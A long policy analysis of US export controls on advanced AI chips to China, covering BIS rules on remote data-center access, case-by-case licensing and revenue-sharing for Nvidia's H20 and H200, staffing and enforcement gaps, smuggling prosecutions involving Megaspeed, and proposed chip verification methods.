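According to the Korean news site iNews24's *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (2026), the exemption applies only under certain conditions. To rely on it confidently, an operator would need evidence of what the chips are doing. It could put the exempt chips on a separate network, log the jobs they run, and reserve a contractual right to inspect them. But many customers rent whole machines and do not let the operator see their programs.

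Electricity use and network traffic can give outsiders some clues about what rented chips are being used for. Serving recommendations takes more computing when more people are online, while training a language model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks. But companies also have to train their recommender systems, which can look much like training a language model.

Some programs will be hard to classify even with full access. A social media company might train a language model to read posts so that its recommender system can match them to users. That model could also write software or answer questions about chemistry. To apply the exemption, data centers have to find out how Chinese customers use the chips, which BIS itself has struggled to do.

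### One customer and two providers

A Chinese developer rents 500 H100s from a company in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and another 500 from an unrelated company in Singapore. Each provider supplies 7.9 million TPP, which is under the limit, but the developer has 15.8 million in total.

If the two data centers are not connected, neither seems to need a license, because the limit applies to a single data center or to linked ones, not to everything a customer rents around the world. Splitting the order is a loophole in the strict sense for running a finished model, since the developer can run a separate copy at each site without connecting them.

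Training one model across both sites is harder, because the chips have to exchange data. The developer might connect the sites itself, and Morrison Foerster notes that digital links can make data centers "linked". But each provider would see only its own half and might not know it was part of a larger cluster. Clusters that span several sites are likely to become more common. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that limits on power and cooling are pushing the largest clusters past single data centers, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to join sites in different regions.

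BIS could close this loophole by applying the limit to the total computing power each customer rents from all providers. Providers would then have to ask customers what else they rent, and could not reliably check the answers without sharing customer records with competitors or BIS.

### A lease through a reseller

A Singapore firm leases 2,000 H100s from a Malaysian data center and rents them to the local subsidiary of a Chinese AI company. The chips total 31.7 million TPP, and the user's ultimate parent is in China. The rule covers indirect access through a reseller, so the data center's supplier needs a license if it knows about the arrangement when it ships the chips. If the subsidiary becomes a customer after the chips ship, whoever makes the transfer, such as the data center's owner or operator, needs the license instead.

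It may be difficult to decide which company provides the computing power. According to Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, the New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for China's Alibaba in a Johor data center owned by the Malaysian group YTL. In an arrangement like this, one company may own the building, another run the machines and a third use them. A landlord that supplies only space and electricity could argue that it provides no computing power, but the company running the machines would find it hard to argue this.

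Malaysia has responded by addressing data center operators as well. It said on November 12 that it was considering a law to oversee data centers and their use of advanced chips, according to iNews24, which cites Reuters. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the government told data centers on November 18 that they must comply with the American rules. Six days later, CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reported advice not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on an American blacklist, including Megaspeed. Operators can follow that advice by checking for seven names, but they will find it much harder to identify a new company set up to get around it.

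### A data center that changes customers

A German operator bought 1,000 H100s in 2025 for a carmaker that was developing driving software. In March 2027 the carmaker leaves, and a Chinese AI company offers to rent all the chips. The operator needs a license before it gives the Chinese company access, because the new contract would change the chips' use and take the operator over the limit. It needs one even though nobody broke a rule in 2025 and the chips will stay in the same room.

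The operator has never dealt with BIS and may not know that American law still applies to machines it has owned for two years. If it applies for a license, it may have to leave the chips idle for months while officials decide. It could more simply rent 757 chips to the Chinese company and find another customer for the other 243. That would comply with the text of the rule, and the Chinese company would get about three-quarters of the chips it wanted.

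BIS would struggle to detect a violation, because nothing is shipped and no customs form records the change. It depends on operators to report themselves or on others to report them. A careful operator would therefore screen the ownership of every new customer, including those in countries that no chip rule names.

### Were the earlier rentals legal?

In the November rule, BIS also made claims about the legal status of earlier data center projects in which companies from China and other D:5 countries had remote access. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable assertions."

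There is a strong case that most of these rentals were legal. BIS had treated remote computing as outside its regulations since 2009, and Wiley concludes that before November 2026 the controls did not bar data centers from offering it to customers in places where exporting the chips themselves would have required a license. Supporters of the rule described the situation similarly. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years".

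A rental project looks more legally doubtful when the chips were bought for a particular Chinese customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says its existing headquarters test requires a license to export advanced chips "for" a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. If a Malaysian firm bought 5,000 H100s at a Chinese company's request, installed them to that company's design and rented them to nobody else, BIS could argue that the chips were for the Chinese company from the start. The 2009 opinion would not settle the dispute, because it covered the supply of computing capacity rather than the purpose of the original shipment. An operator with hundreds of customers, one of them Chinese, would face much less legal risk.

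The 90-day period also leaves it unclear whether earlier rentals were legal. It would be strange for BIS to let operators seek permission to continue if it considered every earlier rental illegal, but it has not promised to overlook what they did before. An operator that applies for a license will presumably have to describe its existing service, and BIS could use that description as evidence against it if it takes the stricter view. If the operator doesn't apply, it risks losing its supply of chips. Lawyers advising these companies have until February to decide how much to rely on a 2009 opinion.

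## Licenses granted case by case and sales with conditions

At the start of April 2025, Nvidia could send its H20 chip to China without a license because the chip was below the limits in entry 3A090. Two weeks later, Nvidia needed a license. BIS had not changed the entry, but the government had imposed the requirement in a private letter to the company. BIS can also keep a license requirement but change how officials judge applications, as it did in January 2026 for the much more powerful H200.

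### Letters to a single company

BIS can inform a company that it needs a license for an item if BIS sees too great a risk that the item will reach a forbidden use or user. Export lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter. The requirement begins when the company receives the letter. BIS does not publish these letters.

Some letters have come shortly before a rule. In August 2022 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to send the A100 and H100 to China, six weeks before the first chip rule imposed that requirement on every exporter. In November 2024 an order stopped TSMC's shipments of AI chips to China, about two months before the foundry rule. In both cases officials used a letter to act at once while BIS finished the general rule.

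| | Letter to one company | New review policy | New license requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the terms | The recipient and anyone it tells | Everyone, but decisions on applications are confidential | Everyone |
| Treatment of rivals | A rival can sell a similar chip until it gets its own letter | One standard, which officials may apply differently to similar cases | The same requirement for all exporters |
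| What a company can contest | The letter, if it is willing to challenge the agency that decides its other licenses | A refusal, by appealing within the Commerce Department | The published text, mainly through comments |

Companies have little ability to challenge any of these in court, because most of the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply. A company can still argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. That argument is easier to make against a published rule, since outsiders can read the rule and support the challenge.

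### The H20 in 2025

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to send China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or speed of connection to other chips. Five days later, officials said the requirement would last indefinitely. They cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in AI chips, disclosed a similar requirement for its MI308.

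The letter dealt with a weakness in the published limits, which did not cover the memory bandwidth that made the H20 good at running models. But other companies had no official text to consult. They knew about the letter because Nvidia is publicly traded and had to tell investors, whereas a private company could have kept it secret.

In July, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licenses for the chip it had restricted three months earlier. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to trade talks over Chinese magnets and argued that the United States should sell Chinese developers enough to keep them "addicted" to American technology.

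The following month, news outlets reported that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling these chips in China in return for licenses. President Trump said he had asked for 20 percent and that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had bargained him down. Nvidia told investors in late August that officials expected 15 percent or more but had published no regulation requiring it.

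Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied building in, and discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so a 15 percent share would have been $7.5 million.

### The limits for the H200

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent going to the United States. The law firm Covington (2026) describes this as a revenue-sharing agreement, while a law-firm alert on JD Supra calls it a fee, a term that has legal significance.

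The Bureau of Industry and Security put the policy into effect on January 15, 2026. It can now review applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. Applications for stronger chips still face a presumption of denial.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | Under both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
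| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B30A, as reported | About 28,000 | About 4,000 | No, because of its TPP |
| Nvidia B300 | About 56,000 | About 8,000 | No |

The MI325X is 82 points of TPP below the limit. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit an earlier BIS limit, but BIS seems to have set this one to fit existing chips, since it names the H200 and the MI325X as examples.

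BIS also made it harder to design a chip for the Chinese market just under the new threshold. Its summary of the rule limits the policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. The amended regulation does not repeat that date, but it contains a volume cap with a similar effect. For each chip model, a company may send China and Macau no more than half the computing power it has shipped to American customers, so the cap is zero for a model that nobody has bought in the United States.

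If American customers have received 600,000 chips, the cap allows China to receive 300,000, which leaves the United States with two-thirds of the two countries' combined total. Sales to other countries don't count on either side. The cap is thus somewhat stricter than the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) says, which is that it ensures at least half of a product's supply serves the American market.

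### Ten thousand H200s for Shenzhen

Suppose a cloud company in Shenzhen orders 10,000 H200s from Nvidia. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but the new policy covers only exports from the United States, so an application to ship them directly from Taiwan would still face a presumption of denial.

Nvidia must show that at least 20,000 H200s have gone to American customers, or more if it has already sold some to China. It must also certify that the sale will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, and that production for China will not take factory capacity from chips of the same or a more advanced generation for American users. These promises are hard to check because, when factories are full, almost any chip made for China uses capacity that could have served another customer, and BIS would have to judge whether that customer was American.

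The application must also describe the Shenzhen company's physical security and how it screens its own customers. If the company will rent out the chips, Nvidia must list the intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Military users and companies on the Entity List are not allowed access.

Another condition bars a cloud provider from transferring the weights of models that customers train on the chips to anyone the license does not name, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing a model's weights for anyone to download, which several Chinese developers do routinely. BIS does not explain whether it intended this, and it could not undo the transfer once the weights were online.

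Before the chips leave the United States, an independent American laboratory has to confirm their performance, which it can do by testing a sample from each batch. The lab cannot have a stake in the sale beyond its fee, and BIS can disqualify it at any time for any reason. The test would catch a more powerful chip sold as an H200, but it does not check who will use the chip. The testing requirement also forces Nvidia to bring chips from Taiwan into the United States, where they become subject to a tariff.

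The same Shenzhen company could not get these terms for a data center in Malaysia, where it would still face a presumption of denial. This restriction makes more sense as a way to keep sales where BIS can count them and the government can tax them than as a way to monitor the chips, because American officials usually find it easier to work with Malaysian authorities than with Chinese ones.

### A tariff instead of a fee

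The Export Control Reform Act forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with an application for an export license, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The reported payment of 15 percent of H20 revenue to the government looked like such a fee or tax. A company that could not sell without a license had little choice but to pay, though the government could call the payment voluntary.

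The 25 percent payment is based on a different law, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. On January 14, 2026, President Trump used it to impose a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips. The performance limits that define this group are similar but not identical to those in the BIS rule. Covington concludes that the tariff would presumably apply to foreign-made chips imported for the required testing.

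The legal defense is that the company owes the tariff because it imports a chip, whether or not BIS later allows the export. BIS charges nothing for the license, and Congress has authorized the tariff separately. On this view, neither prohibition applies.

The exemptions weaken that defense. According to Morgan Lewis, the tariff does not apply to chips for American data centers, research, start-ups, the public sector, repairs and replacements in the United States, or most consumer and industrial uses. It therefore falls mainly on chips that will be re-exported, which BIS has required companies to bring into the United States first. The President also tied the tariff to his promise of 25 percent from H200 sales.

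A court might treat the chip tariff as a tax on exports, despite its name. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exporters that the government had defended as a user fee. But exporters paid that charge when they loaded goods for export, whereas the chip tariff is due when the chips arrive in the United States. The tariff is therefore easier to defend than the 15 percent share, though it is clearly connected to exports. It may never come before a judge, because the companies paying it want the government's permission to sell.

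The tariff may also raise less than a quarter of the sales revenue, because customs officials apply it to the value at import. If Nvidia declared a chip at $20,000 and sold it for $30,000, it would pay $5,000, or about 17 percent of the sale. Customs law often refunds duty on goods that an importer later exports, so the government keeps the money only if it withholds that refund.

### Approvals without many deliveries

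BIS expected the new policy to lead to roughly 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when officials do not presume denial. The forecast did not include how many chips each application might cover.

In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released confidential license records under a provision of the Export Control Reform Act. Its *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000. The approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to a Reuters report published by Deccan Chronicle, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

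If all the approved chips were H200s, they would have a combined TPP of about 13.9 billion, nearly 18 times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed an ordinary country through 2027. Under the volume cap, American customers would need to have received at least 1.76 million H200s. Approving all 3.4 million requested chips would have required American customers to have received 6.8 million, so the cap alone may have ruled out many of the requests.

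As of May 11, the license records listed these chips as approved but not shipped. On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told Congress that the number shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). About ten Chinese companies had permission to buy them by then.

Nvidia's sales of licensed data-center products to China then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, but its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on November 17 that the company was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters report. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia also left such sales out of its forecast for the next quarter.

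That revenue is hard to convert into a number of chips. Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to enter mainland China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At an assumed price of $25,000 each, they would be worth $15 billion, while $2.4 billion would buy only 96,000. Nvidia may not yet have recorded some of the chips as sold, or the sources may have overestimated the stockpile. BIS has not published a figure that would settle the question.

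For BIS's purposes, any chips in Hong Kong have already reached China. Whether a Chinese developer can use them depends on the Chinese government.

### Beijing's limits on the same chips

Chinese officials had shown little enthusiasm for the H200 from the start. Covington notes that around the time BIS issued its rule, they reportedly told several companies that they would approve imports only in special cases, such as academic research. White House adviser David Sacks said that China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

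By summer Beijing had adopted its own case-by-case system. The Information reported in July that Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek could get permission to buy limited quantities for training, and that total approvals might stay below 200,000 chips. Officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors to run finished models. One of Reuters's sources said several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the months before November.

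James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that each company had to keep most of its US-licensed chips outside the mainland. This conflicts with the US conditions, because BIS offers case-by-case review only for users in China or Macau. Keeping the chips in Hong Kong satisfies both governments, since Beijing treats it as a separate customs territory. This may help explain why so many chips are reportedly there, although any held in warehouses are not being used to train models.

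Chinese buyers still want Nvidia's chips. At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Reuters also reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker and comply with the export limits. The cards have a combined list price above $35 billion. The companies ordered more than three times as many chips as BIS approved under the H200 policy, and none of that policy's conditions apply to these cards.

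### What the sales are supposed to achieve

President Trump said the policy would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Taxpayers have gained little so far. A quarter of $2.4 billion is $600 million, less than the federal government spends in an hour. Nvidia and AMD keep the rest and can spend some of it on research, but that benefit depends on sales that Nvidia has now stopped.

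Kessler argued in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that controlled sales would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem". Supporters believe that Chinese developers who use Nvidia chips will keep writing software for them, which makes it harder to switch to Huawei later. This view has a sound basis, because Chinese chips do not yet match the H200 for training, especially when developers also use Nvidia's software.

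The argument also holds only if American chips replace sales of Chinese ones, which is doubtful while computing power is scarce. If Huawei can sell every processor it makes, an imported H200 adds to China's total computing power. The tripling of unofficial prices suggests that buyers cannot get enough of what they want. Huawei would lose sales only if its production grew faster than demand.

Sales can make China dependent on American chips only if Beijing also cooperates, and it has no reason to. Chinese officials can allow some H200s for training and steer other work to domestic processors, which puts American chips where they help most and still leaves Chinese chipmakers a large market. Officials have been able to limit the risk of dependence. Supporters of the sales can fairly reply that Beijing would not restrict the chips if that risk were imaginary, but the restrictions show only that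 officials take it seriously.

Licensing gives BIS information that it doesn't get when chips are smuggled. An application names the buyer, its intended remote users and its security measures. This information is useful only if it is accurate, and most of it comes from companies that want the sale to go ahead. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. Nvidia's applications also named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that the committee's chairman suspects of being fronts for smuggling. The New York Times had found that their offices were empty. Still, Congress could identify the two firms only because Nvidia had named them.

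### What critics fear

Opponents of the sales argue that more computing power helps China's armed forces as well as its companies. All four buyers that the committee highlighted are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they received about 31 percent of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this raised doubts about whether the Commerce Department had done a serious security review.

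The Pentagon's list is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it covers large companies with mainly civilian businesses, and BIS uses a different definition of a military user when it reviews a license. According to Bloomberg Law, the Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licenses. But if Chinese policy ties civilian research to the defense sector, as BIS has argued since 2022, even an honest civilian buyer may not be able to keep its work from the military.

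Critics also doubt that the conditions can be enforced after delivery. The United States can't recover H200s already in a Chinese data center, though BIS can refuse future chips to a company that breaks its promises. That threat weakens once the company has enough chips or expects its own government to block the next shipment.

Accounts differ on how carefully officials reviewed the applications. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said they seemed to approve licenses with little scrutiny. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals. Nvidia replied that the process took more than half a year and came with strict conditions, and BIS said that several agencies take part in its decisions. The stock analyst Stacy Rasgon pointed out that officials had approved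 only about one in four of the chips requested. But a company expecting cuts may ask for more than it needs, so the ratio is weak evidence of how good the review was.

The 25 percent charge on H200 sales to Chinese buyers adds another reason for suspicion, because the government earns money only when it approves a sale. The charge also does nothing to reduce any security risk from the chips. The sums are too small to matter to the federal budget, but they may matter to officials whom the President expects to deliver the deal he announced, and to foreign governments deciding whether American security warnings are sincere.

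After the committee released the records, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's exports to China needed no further restrictions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Because officials review applications case by case, they can refuse the next one for the H200 without a new rule, even though they approved the last one. A Chinese company planning a data center around the chip has to allow for that possibility.

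## Whether the rules can be administered and enforced

Case-by-case review gives officials more to judge in each application, and after a sale someone has to find out whether the buyer kept its promises. Four questions test whether companies and officials can make a chip rule work:

- Can an exporter tell what the rule requires?
- Can BIS decide an application in time for the sale?
- Can anyone detect a violation?
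- Is the likely penalty large enough to deter one?

The same rule can be easier to administer than to enforce. An exporter can compare a chip's specifications with the limits in entry 3A090 in minutes, but that comparison doesn't show where the chip will be a year later.

### Complaints about the text

For its December 2024 study of the October 2022 and October 2023 rules, GAO analyzed 145 public comments and interviewed four chip companies, one outside lawyer and two trade associations. It sorted their complaints into ten kinds. Companies found the rules too broad, too complex and unclear. They complained about the cost of compliance, too little time to prepare, and too little coordination with industry and with foreign governments. They also reported lost business, lost competitiveness and confusion among their suppliers. Some could not tell whether an appliance counted as a "computer",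 and one complaint was that two engineers could read the same provision in completely different ways.

GAO reported that BIS responded by clarifying some rules, simplifying the text of a control entry, posting answers to common questions, meeting with companies, asking for comments and creating three license exceptions.

The study is good evidence of the kinds of difficulty companies had, but not of how common each was. GAO worked from BIS's summaries of the comments, and companies with no complaints have less reason to comment. The people it interviewed disagreed on which problem was worst. GAO also did not assess whether the rules achieved their aims, so its findings cannot show whether clearer rules would have kept more chips out of China.

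Some interviewees said BIS had become better at handling these problems, but they still wanted it to answer questions sooner and to publish proposed rules before issuing binding ones. BIS's worry about stockpiling is a reason to collect comments after a rule takes effect, but it does not justify waiting long to read them. In October 2024, the bureau was still reviewing some of the comments on the rules it had issued a year earlier.

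### Guidance that raised new questions

When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it also issued guidance on advanced chips made in China. It wrote that the makers of certain chips, including Huawei's Ascend processors, had probably violated US export controls, and that a company might break the rules by taking "any action with respect to" those chips.

Industry representatives complained about this wording at a meeting the following month, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is ‘Incredibly Unclear,’ Industry Officials Say*. Aaron Woolf of the Semiconductor Industry Association said the phrase allowed different legal interpretations. Companies that ship otherwise uncontrolled goods often cannot tell whether one of these chips is involved, so they did not know whether routine sales could be violations. Woolf said several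 of the warning signs BIS had published for exporters also raised new questions.

The AI Diffusion Rule also caused confusion. Woolf said some companies had heard that they could still use its license exceptions, although BIS planned to rescind the rule. Felice Laird, a consultant and former Commerce official, said she would not feel comfortable telling a client to ignore a regulation because of a notice on a website. GAO later issued a decision on BIS's non-enforcement policy. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the decision distinguishes more clearly between ordinary enforcement discretion and a blanket policy that effectively suspends a regulation. Pillsbury concluded that the rule was still legally in effect and that companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take.

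Laird was right to be cautious, because an exporter could not tell from the regulations alone which rules BIS would enforce. The formal rescission in November 2026 settled that question, but exporters still have to work through hundreds of pages of chip controls. Laird called it "unrealistic" to expect every company to comply thoroughly.

BIS could reduce the problem by explaining its rules more, but it seems to be explaining them less. Powers (2026) writes in *Mind the Gap* that the Commerce Department is emphasizing enforcement and engaging less with industry. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* adds that government training and outreach have slowed. A small exporter that faces higher penalties and gets fewer answers may give up lawful sales as well as doubtful ones.

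### More applications for the same staff

BIS's budget rose by $97 million between 2013 and 2024, to about $190 million. Funded positions rose from 403 to 585, but GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) shows that 104 of the 182 new positions went to an office that deals with foreign threats to American communications and information technology. The part of BIS that reviews licenses and writes export rules gained one position.

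| | 2013 | Latest in GAO's study | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions for licensing and rules | 217 | 218 (2024) | Less than 1 percent |
| License applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 (2023) | Up 53 percent |
| Enforcement positions | 171 | 247 (2024) | Up 44 percent |
| Checks on foreign buyers | 1,033 | 1,509 (2023) | Up 46 percent |
| Preventive actions and cases leading to charges | 1,403 | 1,846 (2023) | Up 32 percent |

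On these figures, annual applications per licensing and rules position rose from about 114 to 174. Only some of the employees in these positions review licenses, so the average reviewer handles more applications than these figures show.

The chip rules account for few of the license applications BIS receives. BIS expected about 375 more a year from the foundry rule and 100 from the H200 policy, together little more than 1 percent of the 2023 total. But the number of applications understates the work of reviewing them, because a single H200 application can cover tens of thousands of chips, and officials have to consider the volume cap, factory capacity and the buyer's remote users.

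Officials also have trouble getting information that the government already holds. BIS writes reports on how risky some foreign buyers are and stores them on a classified website that few people in other departments can open. Energy Department officials told GAO that they did not always know such a report existed. Officials in the reviewing departments said they had sometimes recommended refusing a license only because the dispute process would give them the full file. A shared database might solve this problem, but more staff would not.

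Defense Department officials identified seven licenses from which they said BIS had removed conditions after the departments had agreed on them. BIS acknowledged doing so for five, and said the conditions repeated the exporter's promises or did not apply to the sale. Even if BIS was right about all five, the other departments had approved those sales with conditions that BIS then removed without telling them. Chip sales to China now depend heavily on such conditions.

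GAO found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last attempted one in 2016. About 9 percent of BIS positions were vacant in late 2024. *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (Bloomberg Law, April 2026) reported licensing bottlenecks, departing staff and a lack of policy direction. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, more than twice its 2024 budget. A bipartisan Senate bill would reform how BIS administers licenses and set up technical advisory committees (Bennet, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*, 2026).

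### Checks that nobody finished

After some shipments, BIS sends an officer to check whether the buyer still has the goods and is using them as promised. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined these visits in China and Hong Kong. In fiscal years 2020 through 2024, BIS selected 642 of more than 9.3 million exports for a visit, or about one in 14,600.

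The ratio overstates the problem, because many exports are ordinary goods and BIS looks for high-risk shipments to check. BIS's handling of the selected cases is harder to excuse. The auditors found 99 checks still open in BIS's system, including 23 that officers had never carried out. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, BIS had failed to put Chinese companies with unsatisfactory results on its internal watch list. In five, it had not opened a preliminary investigation.

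BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. Their software could not alert them to overdue cases, so a supervisor had to open each file to check. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations. It added the companies to its watch list, opened investigations, or did both.

These visits would miss much of the diversion that worries BIS most. If a smuggler's paperwork lists Malaysia as a server's destination, the server is not recorded as an export to China, and no officer in China will look for it.

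### What the government knew about Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips, shows how hard it can be to act on suspicion. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. Nvidia says it did so voluntarily, since BIS had neither put Megaspeed on the Entity List nor sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter about it.

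In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, former officials allege that the department's leadership failed to act on evidence of smuggling. The lack of a letter may also have an innocent explanation, because investigators sometimes avoid warning anyone while they collect evidence. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee has asked the department for a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025, which would show whether BIS warned other suppliers.

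Nvidia's own checks are also in question. Two House committees interviewed Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, for 11 hours on December 1, 2026. He could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks the company had made, according to *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said Huang now accepted that some Nvidia chips had reached China. Huang maintains that Nvidia complied with the law and never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them.

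The day before the interview, Nvidia announced that it was expanding its export control and national security programs (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). These programs matter because Nvidia sees orders that BIS does not. But Nvidia may know little about a chip's last owner if the chip has changed hands several times. Nvidia is also generally not liable for a resale unless it knew of the planned diversion.

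### Prosecutions and penalties

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert servers containing advanced American AI technology to China. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* values the servers at billions of dollars. One of the men co-founded Super Micro, an American server maker.

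On December 8, prosecutors brought a new indictment that linked the case to Megaspeed. They allege that a Chinese national, working with two of the men charged in March, financed the purchase of servers for Megaspeed and its customers and arranged their shipment to China. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that this appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially tied Megaspeed to chip smuggling. Prosecutors did not accuse Nvidia or Huang of taking part, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

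A notice from a Maryland state agency, MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026), describes another case announced in March, involving a smaller sum. Prosecutors allege that three people tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and send them illegally to China through Thailand.

BIS can also impose penalties without a criminal trial. Kharon, a company that sells compliance data, describes a series of large penalties in early 2026, almost all over sales to the Chinese foundry SMIC. One exporter had not waited for a license because it was worried about delay. Slow licensing does not excuse that, but it makes the law harder to obey. The penalties followed long investigations, so they are weak evidence of how well BIS is catching violations now.

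A fine deters a smuggler only if the chance of having to pay it is high enough. Suppose a reseller buys a server for $300,000 in Malaysia and can sell it for $400,000 in China. The maximum fine is twice the value of the transaction, or $800,000. If the reseller cares only about money and expects the maximum fine, the chance of paying it must exceed one in eight to deter the sale. If a shortage raises the Chinese price to $900,000, the profit rises to $600,000 and the maximum fine to $1.8 million, so the chance must exceed one in three. Smuggling therefore becomes harder to deter when the controls make chips scarcer in China.

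Prison can deter people whom a fine would not. The Export Control Reform Act allows sentences of up to 20 years, but the authorities must first arrest the defendant. In March, the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* listed one of the three men as a fugitive. A front company can also close before BIS collects a fine. Large exporters have more to lose, including their good standing with BIS, which decides their licenses, so penalties probably deter them more than they deter smugglers.

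### Ten ways to check on a chip

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the chip controls depend on someone being able to verify how buyers use chips and detect diversion through other countries, but do not provide the means to do so. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose ten methods that they think BIS, exporters or independent auditors could introduce within about a year. They rated the methods' effectiveness by judgment rather than by testing.

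| Method | What it checks | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Whether a sample of chips went where the papers say | Low | Forged papers |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are in the building | High | Cost, and equipment staged for the visit |
| Fixed video cameras | The same, from a distance | Medium | Faked video |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | The same, where fixed cameras are impractical | Medium | Staging or faked video |
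| Random return request | Whether the owner can quickly hand over a particular chip | High | Needs a chip registry and trained staff |
| Response time | How near a running chip is to a known server | High | Cannot see chips in transit or storage |
| Stricter customer checks | Who the buyer is and who owns it | Medium | Hidden owners, and no monitoring after the sale |
| Audits of customer checks | Whether the exporter did them properly | Medium | Exporters may leave out some customers |
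| Comparison with the customer's business | Whether the stated use is plausible | Low | Front companies |
| Audits of cloud providers | How much computing each customer received | Medium | Customers can use several providers |

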